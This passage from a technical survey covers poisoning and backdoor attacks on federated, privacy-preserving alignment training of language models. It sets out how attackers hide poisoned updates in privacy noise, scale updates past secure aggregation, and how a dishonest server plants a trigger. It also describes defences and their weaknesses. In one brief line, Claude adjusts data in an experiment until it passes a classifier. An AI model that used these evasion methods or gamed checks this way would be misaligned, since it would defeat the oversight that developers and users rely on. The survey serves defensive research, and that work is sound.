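DeepSight's results are the clearest example of noise hiding poisoned updates. It removed almost every poisoned update that lacked noise, leaving an attack success rate of 10.7%, about what one would expect without a backdoor, since there are ten digits. When the attackers added noise, DeepSight removed no updates. The noise barely weakened the backdoor, which still worked 96.6% of the time without a filter.

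Multi-Krum and FreqFed did the opposite, keeping nearly all the poisoned updates that had no noise and fewer of those that did. The vector example suggests why. Suppose 24 honest contributors add noise to a million weights and six attackers don't. The squared distance is about 20,000 between two honest updates, 10,000 between an honest and a poisoned one, and nearly zero between two poisoned ones. Multi-Krum adds up the distances to each update's 22 nearest neighbours, which gives a poisoned update a score of about 170,000 and an honest one about 380,000. The server keeps the updates with the lowest scores, so it picks the poisoned ones first. A check on length would catch these attackers, because their updates have a length of 1 and everyone else's have a length of about 100, but it would not catch attackers who add noise as instructed.

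At ε = 5, noise does not hide poison from every filter, but more noise makes hiding easier. When the attackers added noise, FreqFed kept 6% of poisoned updates and 77% of honest ones at ε = 10, but 42% and 56% at ε = 1, where privacy is stronger and there is more noise. The extra noise weakened the backdoor, but it helped the attackers more by impairing the filter, so the attack's success rate rose from 11% to 61%.

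DeepSight's 4% is also close to its best result. With two attackers per round, it kept 73% of the poisoned updates sent without noise, and the attack succeeded 68% of the time. It seems to detect poisoned updates only when there are several similar ones. In the running example, five of 1,000 contributors are attackers, so a round of 30 would usually contain none and rarely more than one.

The honest contributors added noise in both halves of the table, so the comparison shows what attackers gain by adding noise too. It does not show how well the filters would work without any noise.

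Noise made little difference, however, when Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify tweets as positive or negative. DeepSight kept every poisoned update with or without noise, and the attack succeeded almost every time. Flame removed 99% of the poisoned updates in both cases. The result for digits may therefore not carry over to language.

A coordinated attack designed to exploit the privacy noise succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences, across three image datasets and the tweets.

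All of these models were small classifiers, the largest was an image model, and none generated text. A fifth of the contributors in each round were malicious, a much larger share than most alignment projects would probably face. The geometry should be at least as unfavourable for a language model, which has far more weights, although training only a small set of added weights would reduce the problem. Nobody can infer from a digit classifier how visible a poisoned update would be in alignment training.

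### What the countermeasures cost

Li and colleagues tested several defenses against the coordinated attack. Some filters kept more poisoned updates than honest ones, so a server might do better by keeping only the updates they rejected. This could work for one way of dividing the data among contributors, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers divided it differently, and the operator of a real server would not know which case applied.

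Weaker privacy helped some filters. On MNIST at ε = 10, the attack's success rate fell to between 11% and 14% under Multi-Krum, Flame and FreqFed, but stayed above 99% under the other three filters. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 instead of 10 had a similar effect on the first three because it also reduced the noise, but it lowered accuracy from about 91% to between 59% and 67%.

The server can also discard updates at random to try to disrupt the attackers' coordination. This weakened the attack only slightly, while the model's accuracy fell more noticeably.

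Another option is a strict deadline. Attackers who coordinate take longer to reply because they have to exchange messages first. In one illustrative calculation, an honest contributor needed about 5.9 seconds and an attacker about 6.7. A six-second limit would separate them only if everyone had identical hardware and connections. In practice, it would exclude people with slow devices, and the model would learn mostly from those with fast ones.

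Finally, the server can add noise after combining the updates. Enough noise cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but it also cut accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Both layers of noise degrade honest updates, while the coordinated attack is affected mainly by the server's.

If contributors trusted the server to add all the noise, they wouldn't need to add any themselves, and attackers could no longer use that noise to hide poisoned updates. Boudou and colleagues point to two other directions for contributors who don't trust the server. Cryptographic checks could limit what a dishonest contributor can send. Honest contributors could also share random seeds to coordinate their noise, so that the final model needs less of it for the same privacy. They would have to trust one another with the seeds, but they wouldn't have to trust the server.

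## Secure aggregation and checks on contributions that cannot be read

Secure aggregation hides each contributor's update from the server without adding noise, so the model loses almost no accuracy. But the server can no longer compare updates, and most filters for detecting poison in a federation depend on that comparison. For alignment data, this loss seemed small until recently because the filters hardly worked on language models. Experiments from 2026 suggest that better filters do work, so hiding the updates now means losing a more effective defense.

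### How the masks cancel

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each have an update that is a single number. Each pair agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. The masks are 61 for Ana and Ben, 18 for Ana and Carla, and 85 for Ben and Carla. In each pair, the person whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask to their update, and the other subtracts it from theirs. All arithmetic is modulo 100, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 100 is kept.

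| Contributor | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | +61 +18 | 83 |
| Ben | 7 | −61 +85 | 31 |
| Carla | 2 | −18 −85 | 99 |

The server adds 83, 31 and 99 to get 213, or 13 modulo 100, which is the true total of the updates. It learns nothing else from the messages. For example, the server would have received the same three messages if the updates had been 50, 61 and 2 and Ana and Ben's mask had been 15.

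A real update has millions of numbers, each with its own masks, and the modulus is large enough that the total never wraps around. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. Each pair of devices agrees on a short random seed, and both devices expand it into the same long list of masks.

The protocol must also work when people drop out. If Carla's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 83 + 31 = 114, which is 14 modulo 100, when the true total for Ana and Ben is 11, because the masks they share with Carla are still in the sum. To prevent this, each contributor initially splits the secret key that generates their masks into shares and gives the shares to the others. If enough people return their shares of Carla's key, the server can reconstruct her masks and remove them.

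But if Carla's message then arrives late, the server can unmask it by computing 99 + 18 + 85 = 202, or 2. To prevent this, each contributor adds one more private mask and distributes shares of that too. The others reveal shares of either a given contributor's key or that contributor's private mask, but never both.

### What the server can no longer do

Suppose Carla is an attacker and enters 40 instead of 2, which makes the total 51. That total may look suspicious, but all three messages look random, so the server can't tell who caused the change. It can't take a median, leave out the outlier or ban Carla from the next round.

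Nor does the protocol limit how much one contributor can change the total. DP-SGD gets its limit from clipping, but a server cannot clip an update that it cannot see. It can ask contributors to clip their own updates, which an attacker is free to ignore. Zhang and colleagues calculate how far attackers must scale up their updates to replace the combined model with one of their choice:

$$\text{scaling factor} \approx \frac{N}{\eta\,a}$$

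Here N is the number of contributors, a is the number of attackers, and η is the server's step size, which is 1 if the server averages the updates. In the running example, the five attackers would each multiply their change by 200. A server that could read each update would detect this immediately. Zhang and colleagues found that a single attacker could implant a backdoor in an image classifier under the standard secure aggregation protocol.

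### An attack on alignment that filters missed

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested how well filters work on a language model when the server can see every update. Ten contributors with 500 records each fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B, with three taking part in each round. Seven of the ten had ordinary instruction data, such as chatbot conversations. The other three were attackers, whose records paired harmful requests with compliant answers, either taken from a public safety dataset or written by another language model. The attack had no trigger, and the attackers trained normally, without scaling up their updates.

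The researchers then sent the model harmful requests and used a classifier and a cruder search for set phrases to measure how often it answered safely. The table shows one of the four combinations of honest and harmful data.

| Training | Safe according to the classifier | Safe according to the phrase search | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 66% | 83% | 4.19 |
| Attackers, no defence | 11% | 43% | 4.19 |
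| Attackers, best of six filters | 17% | 50% | 4.14 |
| Attackers, then safety fine-tuning by the server | 83% | 78% | 4.18 |

Across all four combinations, the best filter recovered about 5 percentage points on the classifier's measure and 15 on the phrase search. (The paper's abstract says that the attack reduced safety by 70%, that existing defences recovered at most 4 points and that fine-tuning recovered up to 69. On the classifier's measure, the detailed results show a largest fall of 55 points and recoveries of up to 5 and 72.)

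Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between what honest contributors and attackers train the model to do. Honest contributors' records mostly train it to answer questions directly and in detail, and the attackers' records train it to do the same with harmful questions. In a test with contributors from five different datasets, the similarities between updates showed no separate cluster of attackers, and one filter gave two honest contributors a weight of zero.

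On this evidence, a developer who adopted secure aggregation would lose very little, because seeing the updates had barely helped.

### Repairing the combined model

The most successful defence in the table needs only the combined model, so it also works with secure aggregation. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 records of its own, a mixture of ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. In the version in the table, another language model wrote these records. When the attacked model wrote them instead, the share of safe answers still rose to 73%. With records from existing datasets, the share was 34%.

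The repaired model was safer than the unattacked model, so much of the gain must have come from the new safety training, whether or not the poison was removed. This hardly matters for an attack without a trigger, because the harmful behaviour shows up in ordinary tests and the server can keep training until it disappears. A backdoor is harder to repair because the server doesn't know the trigger and, as with conditional misalignment, further clean training may only hide the behaviour from standard tests.

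A narrow attack may also be hard to notice in the combined model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes malicious contributors who train a federated model to refuse questions about topics they choose. When 20% of the contributors were malicious, the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, because their records displaced honest data and safety training. A server that tests only the combined model could detect this wider damage, but a smaller group of attackers might not cause it.

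### Filters that do work on language models

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the updates did contain a usable signal for detecting attackers. They trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, using only the changes to the added weights in the model's first layer. With three attackers among ten contributors, the share of safe answers was 15% without a defence and 21% with the best of seven earlier filters. The best version of their method raised it to 77%, about the same as with no attackers.

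So the updates look alike only when a filter measures overall distance. That distance adds up differences across millions of weights, most of which have nothing to do with the attack. A trained classifier can rely more on the few differences that matter.

The classifier needs training examples that resemble the attack. Its own came from the same datasets as the attack, although not from the same records. Contributors must also start from the same random weights that were used in its training, and a classifier trained for one language model may not work on another. Its precision fell as training went on and the combined model changed. The best version avoids this drop by having each contributor train a separate set of weights purely for inspection. But an attacker with modified software could presumably train that set on harmless data.

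A change of subject matter can also weaken the classifier. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a federated model on a series of safety topics. When they introduced the third topic, which included fraud and deception, the average share of safe answers fell from 93% to 53% under one version of Tao and colleagues' method, and from 95% to 83% under the version with separate inspection weights. When they updated the classifier for each topic, the share fell only to 88%, but this requires new labelled examples of malicious updates every time.

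*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids labelled examples by looking for contributors whose updates are too similar. Attackers who share a goal tend to send similar updates, while honest contributors with varied data send more varied ones. The server links any two contributors whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, then looks for contributors with an unusual position in the resulting network. In tests with ten contributors, up to four of them malicious, the method caught 95.5% of attackers on average and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest contributors.

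These tests included backdoors that make a model refuse requests containing a trigger. One of them worked 91% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat without a defence, 90% of the time with the earlier filter FreqFed, and never with FedGraph. Two others still worked 15% and 18% of the time with FedGraph. FedGraph probably works only against several attackers with similar data. Ye and colleagues found no such cluster when their four attackers drew on two different harmful datasets, and a lone attacker cannot form one.

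Both methods require access to individual updates, so they could not be used with secure aggregation without modification. In these experiments, losing them would remove nearly all of the protection against an attack by 30% or 40% of the contributors.

### Poison held by honest contributors

Inspecting contributors' updates helps much less when honest people have poisoned data without knowing it. An attacker could post poisoned conversations online and wait for many contributors to download them. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) spread poisoned records across ten contributors who fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor worked between 93% and 99.5% of the time, even with a trigger as ordinary as the word "Firstly".

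Two filters, Krum and FreqFed, kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the contributors had poisoned records. They failed above half because most updates were then poisoned, so the poisoned ones looked normal. A developer who fears an attack on more than half of the contributors therefore loses little protection by hiding the updates.

Developers can rely on honest contributors to screen their own data if they give them a tool. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, compressed a large safety classifier into one of 25 million parameters, small enough for a phone. The small classifier checks each prompt before federated DPO. If a prompt looks unsafe, the device makes a refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful answer the rejected one. Only the update leaves the device, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

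In the tests, 40% of the prompts were harmful. Without screening, an automated jailbreaking tool got past the trained model's refusals 77% of the time. With screening, the model complied with 14% of plainly harmful requests, but this was an easier test. The classifier checks for unsafe prompts, so a harmless question that begins with "Firstly" would pass. A malicious contributor can also switch the screening off.

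### Comparing the totals of random groups

Zhang and colleagues' protocol, SAFELearning, restores some of the server's ability to compare contributions. It divides contributors into random groups in every round and compares the groups' totals. Suppose the 1,000 contributors in the running example form 50 groups of 20, and every honest update has a length of 1. An honest group's total then has a length of at most 20. If the five attackers multiply their updates by 200, the total of any group with one attacker has a length of around 200 and stands out.

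The attackers must not know who is in which group. Otherwise, a large enough team could place one member in each group and scale up their updates by the same amount, so that all the group totals matched. The protocol also hides the grouping from the server, since a server that could choose the groups might surround one honest person with accomplices and subtract their updates from the total to recover that person's. As a result, the server can't trace an attacker by checking who is repeatedly in bad groups.

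A total over 20 people reveals more about each of them than a total over 1,000, so the server receives only the leading digits of each group's total. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leaks no more than the combined model, which everyone gets anyway. The method requires less computation than the standard protocol because contributors exchange key shares only within their group.

Accuracy can also suffer when the server drops honest contributors along with attackers. In the example, the five attackers would land in five different groups 82% of the time, and dropping those groups would also remove 95 honest contributors.

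On an image classifier, the method reduced the backdoor's success to zero in most cases when there were relatively few attackers. It assumes that attackers have to scale up their updates. Ye and colleagues' attackers did not scale theirs, and Chen and colleagues' attackers scaled theirs by a factor of only 1.2. With attackers like these, the group totals would probably look normal.

### Letting contributors vote on the combined model

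*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) leaves the updates hidden and has contributors test the combined model. After each round, ten randomly chosen contributors run the new model on their own data, compare its errors on each class of image with those of recent models, and vote to reject it if the pattern has changed unusually. If enough of them vote to reject it, the server goes back to the previous model.

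If up to three of the ten voters are malicious, rejecting a model must require at least four votes, so that they can't block a good model alone, and at most seven, so that the honest voters can still reject a bad one. Honest voters also make mistakes, which narrows the range further. Andreina and colleagues required five votes in most tests.

With a history of 20 rounds, the voters caught every attack on two image datasets and wrongly rejected at most 3% of clean models, but with a history of 10 rounds they missed every attack on one of the datasets. Attackers who knew about the defence and adjusted their model to pass it on their own data got through at most 11% of the time. When the server alone tested the model, they got through up to a third of the time, because they could predict the server's data more easily than the data of ten voters.

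The server learns only the votes, but the voters have to download the new model and 21 earlier ones. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 350 gigabytes. If training changes only 3.4 million added weights, as in Tao and colleagues' main tests, the download is about 150 megabytes, which is feasible.

A more serious problem is that voting rejects a whole round without identifying the attacker, who can take part again in the next one. In Ye and colleagues' setup, where three of the ten contributors were attackers and each round used three contributors, 71% of rounds would include at least one attacker, so even a perfect vote would discard most of the training.

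It is also unclear what the voters should measure in a language model, which has no image classes to count errors for. They could ask it harmful questions, but the server can do that itself. To detect a backdoor, the method relies on side effects that appear without the trigger. The attack in these tests replaced the whole model in one round, so its side effects were probably larger than those a few poisoned records in each round would cause.

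### Inspection inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, or *enclave*, that even the device's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. A federation could send every update to such an enclave, which would decrypt the updates, filter them and release only the total. In principle, this would make it possible to use every filter that works on visible updates, including those of Tao and Chen and their colleagues.

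CrowdGuard inspects models on contributors' own devices. Enclaves on those devices run the other contributors' models on local data and compare activity in the hidden layers, where a backdoor may show up before it affects ordinary answers. The enclaves then report which models look poisoned. The server can exclude those models and keep the rest, which a vote on the combined model doesn't allow.

The privacy guarantee depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing or memory use, whereas breaking the masks would mean breaking well-tested cryptography. Running many copies of a large language model inside an enclave on a contributor's device would also be slow, if the device could run them at all. Enclaves in a data centre are more practical, but contributors then have to trust the chip maker and the data centre's physical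 security. A filter that fails on visible updates will also fail inside an enclave.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The contributor first sends the server a *commitment*, which hides the update from the server and prevents the contributor from changing it later. The contributor then proves that the committed numbers satisfy a rule and are the same ones that went into the secure total. If the rule were that no update may exceed 10, Carla could prove it for 2 but not for 40.

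Three protocols from 2021 and 2022 apply this idea to federated learning. In RoFL and ACORN, contributors prove that their updates are within a size limit. EIFFeL can check updates against any rule that the server can write as a public formula, and it leaves those that fail out of the total. The server learns little more than who passed. Contributors must do extra computation that grows with the number of weights, so these methods suit fine-tuning a few million added weights much better than training a whole language model.

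A proved limit on length works like clipping that attackers cannot skip, so it would stop the five attackers from multiplying their updates by 200. But an update within the limit can still be harmful. Suppose training changes 10 million weights, every update has the maximum length of 1, and honest updates have no consistent tendency in the direction that implants the backdoor. Each honest update then moves the model by only about 0.0003 in that direction or the opposite one. These movements mostly cancel, so all 995 together move it by about 0.01. The five attackers can move it by 5 in every round without exceeding the limit.

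Ye and colleagues' attack would probably pass as well. The attackers trained on their harmful records exactly as honest contributors trained on theirs, so there is no reason to expect their updates to be unusually long.

A more ambitious rule might help by requiring contributors to prove that their updates score low enough on Tao and colleagues' classifier. Such a proof is possible in principle because the classifier is little more than a weighted sum over one layer. However, contributors would need to know the formula, and an attacker could then keep adjusting an update until it passed, as Claude did with training data in Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment. No published work seems to have tried such a proof on alignment updates.

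### When the server is the attacker

Contributors use secure aggregation because they don't fully trust the server's operator, who may want more than their data. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) study an operator who plants advertisements. Four contributors train a model to answer medical questions. When a user adds "Can you suggest a clinic?", the model recommends a clinic the operator chose.

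The server can fine-tune the final model on any data before sending it out, but it needs suitable data to avoid being noticed. When the researchers used medical questions and answers generated by a language model, the advertisement appeared 93% of the time, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With the contributors' real data, the advertisement appeared 95% of the time and quality was 7.5.

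A server in a federation doesn't have that data, so the attack reconstructs something similar from the updates. The update to the model's first layer shows roughly which words the training text contained, though not their order. Another language model then turns the list of words into plausible questions and answers. Fine-tuning on these worked almost as well as fine-tuning on the real data, with a success rate of 95% and a quality score of 7.4.

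Secure aggregation did not prevent this in the experiments, even though it hides individual updates from the server. When the server had only the total, the advertisement still appeared between 98% and 100% of the time, and ordinary answers were about as good as before. The server needs only the general vocabulary and style of the data, which the total also contains. These tests had only four or six contributors, and a total over thousands might reveal less.

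The protocol still protects the contributors in a narrower sense. If they were four hospitals, the server could learn what kinds of questions patients ask, but the total would not show which hospital's patients asked them.

Adding noise was no better as a defence. The most noise that could be added without making training fail was far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. That amount roughly halved the quality of the answers, and the advertisement still appeared at least 95% of the time.

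Contributors did better by fine-tuning the model they received on their own clean data. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 80% after 20 steps of five examples each, and to 8% after 100 steps. Ye and colleagues recommend the same kind of repair, but they have the server do it.

Contributors can also check whether the final model differs unusually from the one before. The server's last change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as a normal round's, although a careful attacker could keep it smaller. But an honest server that fine-tunes the combined model on safety data would also make an unusual last change, and contributors could not tell the two apart by size. Cryptographic protocols such as ELSA can verify that the server added up the updates correctly, but accepting only that verified total would rule out the safety fine-tuning along with the backdoor. An honest server could avoid this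 problem by publishing its safety data and training settings, so that contributors could repeat the last step and check that they get the same model.

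## Where to put inspection in a private alignment pipeline

Checks for poison work best on raw data, before anyone adds noise. A developer therefore has to decide which people or machines may read the raw data, and contributors have to accept that choice. Some common checks, such as deleting near-duplicates, can break the privacy guarantee of the training that follows.

### One case under four arrangements

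In the running example, 1,000 contributors, five of them attackers, supply 50 preference pairs each. Suppose every pair offers a cautious answer and a confident one, and the developer only wants to know how often people prefer the cautious one. Honest contributors choose it 70% of the time, and attackers never do. This task is simpler than training a model on the pairs, which makes the arrangements easier to compare. The table gives average results with a contributor-level guarantee of ε = 1.

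| Arrangement | Typical error from the noise | Measured preference for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted team inspects, then adds noise | 0.14 points | 69.65%, or 70% if checks remove the attackers |
| Contributors add noise first | 22 points | 45% |
| Secure aggregation, noise on the sum | 0.14 points | Whatever the attackers choose |
| The same, with proofs that limit each contribution | 0.14 points | 69.65% |
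| Inspection inside secure hardware, then noise | 0.14 points | 69.65%, or 70% if checks remove the attackers |

In the first arrangement, a trusted team sees every prompt, answer and choice, and knows who supplied it. The team can use all the checks described so far, from word screens to comparing annotators, and can ask a contributor about an odd record. One contributor can change the count by at most 50 votes out of 50,000, so a little noise can hide that person. Attackers who pass the checks still have only 50 votes each. If the developer trains a model instead of counting votes, the contributor-level guarantee limits the chance of a backdoor to 4%, as calculated earlier. The main risk is that an employee, a hacker or a court order exposes the raw data, because the guarantee doesn't protect against that.

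If contributors add noise before submitting their data, nobody else sees their true choices. The developer can still screen the prompts and answers if the noise covers only the labels, but can barely compare annotators. If each contributor has a total ε of 1 spread evenly over 50 labels, each label gets ε = 0.02. The contributor's device then flips 49.5% of the labels, and the developer multiplies every label by 100 to correct for the noise. Five attackers who skip the noise therefore have as much influence as 500 honest contributors.

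The developer could instead settle for ε = 1 per label. The error from the noise would fall to 0.4 points and the attackers would lower the result only to 69.4%, but each contributor's 50 labels would have a combined ε of 50. Contributors could also add noise once to their own totals, which would be more accurate than flipping labels at the same level of privacy, but the developer would then have no individual pairs to train on.

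With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total. Each contributor adds noise of about two votes to a count between 0 and 50. That is far too little to hide anyone on its own, but the masks hide the individual counts, and the noise from 1,000 people adds up to the amount the trusted team would have used. Attackers gain almost nothing by leaving out their share of the noise, but they can enter −40,000 instead of a number between 0 and 50 unless contributors must prove that their numbers are within range. For a trained model, the developer can still test and repair the combined result but cannot trace a problem to a contributor.

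Secure hardware lets a program read all the data without showing it to any person. The program can run the trusted team's automatic filters, but nobody can look at a puzzling record and recognise it as an ordinary crime story. The program's messages can also reveal something about a contributor's data, for example by reporting that contributor 412 was rejected. The privacy guarantee for the trained model doesn't cover these messages.

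A compromise is to let trusted reviewers read only the records that the program flags. Draganov and colleagues tested a language-model judge with a 7.8% false alarm rate. At that rate, reviewers would read about 3,900 honest records out of 50,000. That is much better for privacy than reading everything, although the flagged records would probably include many of the most sensitive ones.

### Checks that preserve the guarantee

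If a filter deletes every record that contains a phrase on a fixed list, two datasets that differ in one record before filtering differ in at most one afterwards. The privacy guarantee for training on the filtered data therefore also holds for the raw data. This is true of any rule whose decision about a record depends only on that record, including a language model with fixed instructions. Under a contributor-level guarantee, the decision may depend on all of one contributor's records together.

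In many screens for poison, however, one person's data can affect whether somebody else's data stays. The word screen that Draganov and colleagues tested relies on counts from the whole dataset, and their judge relies on themes from a sample of it. Comparing annotators with the consensus has the same problem, because each annotator helps to set the consensus. For annotators, a simple fix is for the developer to mix in questions whose answers staff have already agreed on, and judge each annotator by those alone.

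A rule can also use something learned from the whole dataset, if the learning was private. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does this to summarise chatbot conversations. It finds the centres of clusters of similar conversations with a differentially private method, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. Once the centres are fixed, each assignment depends on only one conversation. Ordinary clustering lacks this protection because a single record can strongly influence the centres and therefore the assignments (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). The ε values of *Urania*'s separate private steps add up.

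A developer could apply the same reasoning to the loss ranking proposed by Du and colleagues. The developer would train one model at ε = 0.5 to score the records, delete every record with a loss above a cutoff chosen in advance, and train the final model on the rest at ε = 0.5, for a total ε of 1. Deleting the 500 records with the highest loss would also work, because adding one record to the data returns at most one other record to the training set. Both models would need more noise than a single model trained at ε = 1.

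Human judgement is harder to fit into this accounting. A reviewer who notices a strange phrase in three records will look for it in the fourth, so the decision about the fourth depends on the other three. The actual loss of privacy may be small, but no formal guarantee covers it.

### When one record decides whether others stay

Suppose a filter treats two prompts as near-duplicates if they differ by one word, and deletes every prompt that has a near-duplicate. An attacker suspects that a colleague asked a chatbot "Should I tell my boss about my diabetes?" and submits eight versions of the question, each with a different word changed. One replaces "boss" with "landlord", and another replaces "diabetes" with "asthma". Any two versions differ by two words, so if the colleague never asked the question, all eight stay in the data. If the colleague did ask it, the real prompt is a near-duplicate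 of every version, and the filter deletes all nine.

The attacker gives each version the same bizarre answer, then checks whether the trained model has learned it. If it hasn't, the colleague's question was probably in the data. DP-SGD with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would limit the effect of one record to a factor of 2.7. Here, one record changes the training data by eight records, so the limit rises to e⁸, or 2,981.

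Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested this kind of attack on small image classifiers. They created 256 altered copies of one picture, each similar to the original but not to the other copies. They then removed near-duplicates and trained with DP-SGD. When the calculation for DP-SGD gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the attack showed that the whole process had an ε of at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. The calculation was correct, but it covered only the data left after filtering.

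The effect was also large without private training. When the filter deleted all exact duplicates, a single mislabelled copy was enough to identify 98% of the pictures in the training data, with one false alarm in 10,000. Without the filter, the best earlier attack identified about 6%. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a text version, in which an attacker who knows the rest of a medical form works out the one missing word, such as the diagnosis.

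Defences against poisoning can leak in a similar way. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of contributors who send similar updates, because an attacker with several accounts often sends such updates. In one test, an attacker joined a federation training a face classifier, using photographs of the same person who appeared in a target contributor's data. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold reduced the influence of both, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photographs. The attacker could correctly infer whether the target was taking part 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that did not exploit the defence. The test had only five ordinary contributors. FedGraph, which looks for suspiciously similar updates to language models, might have the same weakness.

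The loss of privacy depends on how many records one person can affect. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate it for several filters and private methods. For a method that adds noise once to a computed result (the Laplace mechanism), their bound on the total ε after deduplication is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \varepsilon\,(1 + p)$$

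where p is twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. If no group has more than five records, an ε of 1 becomes at most 11. Replacing near-duplicates with their average is cheaper, because each record moves only a short distance. If the filter merges records within a distance of 0.01, on a scale where no record is longer than 1, the total is at most 1.1.

These bounds are useful only if large groups are rare, and an attacker can create one of these groups on purpose. Hu and colleagues suggest a private test that produces no output when the data look too unusual, and they work it out in detail for a different kind of preprocessing. An attacker might then be able to stop the training by making the data fail the test.

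Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because DP protects a text that appears many times much less than one that appears once. A developer with a contributor-level guarantee can do this more safely by removing duplicates only within each contributor's own records. This would miss copies that several accounts submit, but it cannot make one person's data depend on another's.

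### Synthetic data for reviewers

Reviewers who may not read the real records can read synthetic records instead. The developer trains a generator on the real data with DP, and all of the generator's output has the same privacy guarantee, no matter how many people read it.

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, proposed that engineers look for faults in federated data by inspecting the output of privately trained generative models. In one test, a software fault joined the first two words of 10% of sentences from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. A private generator trained on words missing from the main model's vocabulary produced "i have" and "i am" as single words, which made the fault obvious. The main language model, trained with a contributor-level privacy guarantee, also generated more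 sentences than normal that began with an unknown word. One example privacy level was ε = 9.22 with 342,477 contributors.

In a second test, a fault inverted the colours of handwritten characters on half of the phones, and generated images revealed it. The ε in that simulation was about 10 million, which gives no privacy protection. Augenstein and colleagues estimate that an app with two million users could get an ε between 1.48 and 2.38 with images of the same quality. Both faults were common, and they left open how to find rare ones, such as the poisoning in the running example, which affects only 0.5% of the records.

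In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to alignment data. Annotators normally read users' real prompts before writing or judging answers, so private training alone protects users too late. The researchers trained a generator on 180,000 real chatbot prompts, had it write a million artificial ones, and grouped these into 1,000 clusters. They counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster and added noise to the counts. They then chose artificial prompts in proportion to the noisy counts and used GPT-3.5 to write new answers.

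A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the artificial prompts beat a baseline model in 67.8% of comparisons at ε = 5.98. Training on the real prompts gave 68.9% without DP and 60.7% with it at a similar ε. The artificial prompts were nearly as useful as the real ones, and annotators could read them freely. The privacy unit is one prompt, so a user who wrote 50 prompts gets weaker protection. Yu and colleagues removed duplicates before the private steps, so their ε does not automatically cover the original data.

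Each step makes rare records less likely to appear. The private generator may never learn a phrase that only a few prompts contain. The clusters come from the generator's output, so if it never writes "marmalade Tuesday", no cluster forms for the phrase, and the poisoned questions about Portugal count as ordinary geography questions. Even if a small cluster does form, the method may select nothing from it, because the noise in the counts has a standard deviation of 10. A cluster with five real prompts has a 31% chance of a count of zero or less, in which case none of it is selected.

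*Urania* shows how quickly coverage can fall. The system skips clusters that are too small, extracts keywords from the others, adds noise to the keyword counts, and has a language model write summaries from the keywords alone. When Liu and colleagues lowered the total ε from 17 to 5, the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics covered fell from 72% to 8%. Without noise, the share was 91%. Yet a language model that compared individual summaries preferred the private ones more often than the ordinary ones. A reviewer could therefore find every summary clear and sensible without noticing that most topics were missing.

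Reducing the noise to keep rare records would expose the people who most need protection, because a generator cannot distinguish a patient's rare record from an attacker's. *Position* (2026), a paper about privacy claims for synthetic data, points out that people with rare combinations of attributes are both the hardest to model and the easiest to re-identify.

For preference pairs, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave out the private text. They represent the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each real pair as a list of numbers, compress the list to 20 numbers, and privately group the pairs into five clusters. They then train a simple private reward model for each cluster. For each new pair, a language model writes five answers to a public prompt, and one of the reward models picks the best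 and the worst.

At ε = 2, a small model trained on these pairs beat the human-preferred answer in 56% of comparisons on Anthropic-HH, compared with 37% for DP-SGD on the real pairs. The win rate depends heavily on which language model writes the answers. On another dataset, at ε = 4, Llama-3-8B reached 60% with answers from one model but only 42% with answers from another, below the 46% from DP-SGD on real pairs.

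With this method, a trigger in a poisoned prompt can appear in the new data only if it also occurs in the public prompts. The attackers' pairs can affect the new data only through the compression step, the makeup and sizes of the five clusters, and the reward models. Attackers might be able to shift the model's general preferences this way, but they would probably struggle to plant a backdoor. Reviewers of the new pairs would notice any strong shift but would learn nothing about the attackers' records.

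The usefulness of reviewing synthetic data therefore depends on whether the developer trains the final model on it. If the model is trained only on the synthetic records, reviewers can read all of its training data, and poison that the generator failed to copy does no harm. Poison that looks innocent, as in Phantom Transfer, could still get through. The model also misses the rare refusals that the generator failed to copy. If the developer instead trains on the real records, the attackers' data may affect the model without appearing in the samples that the reviewers approved.

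### What developers' own documents promise

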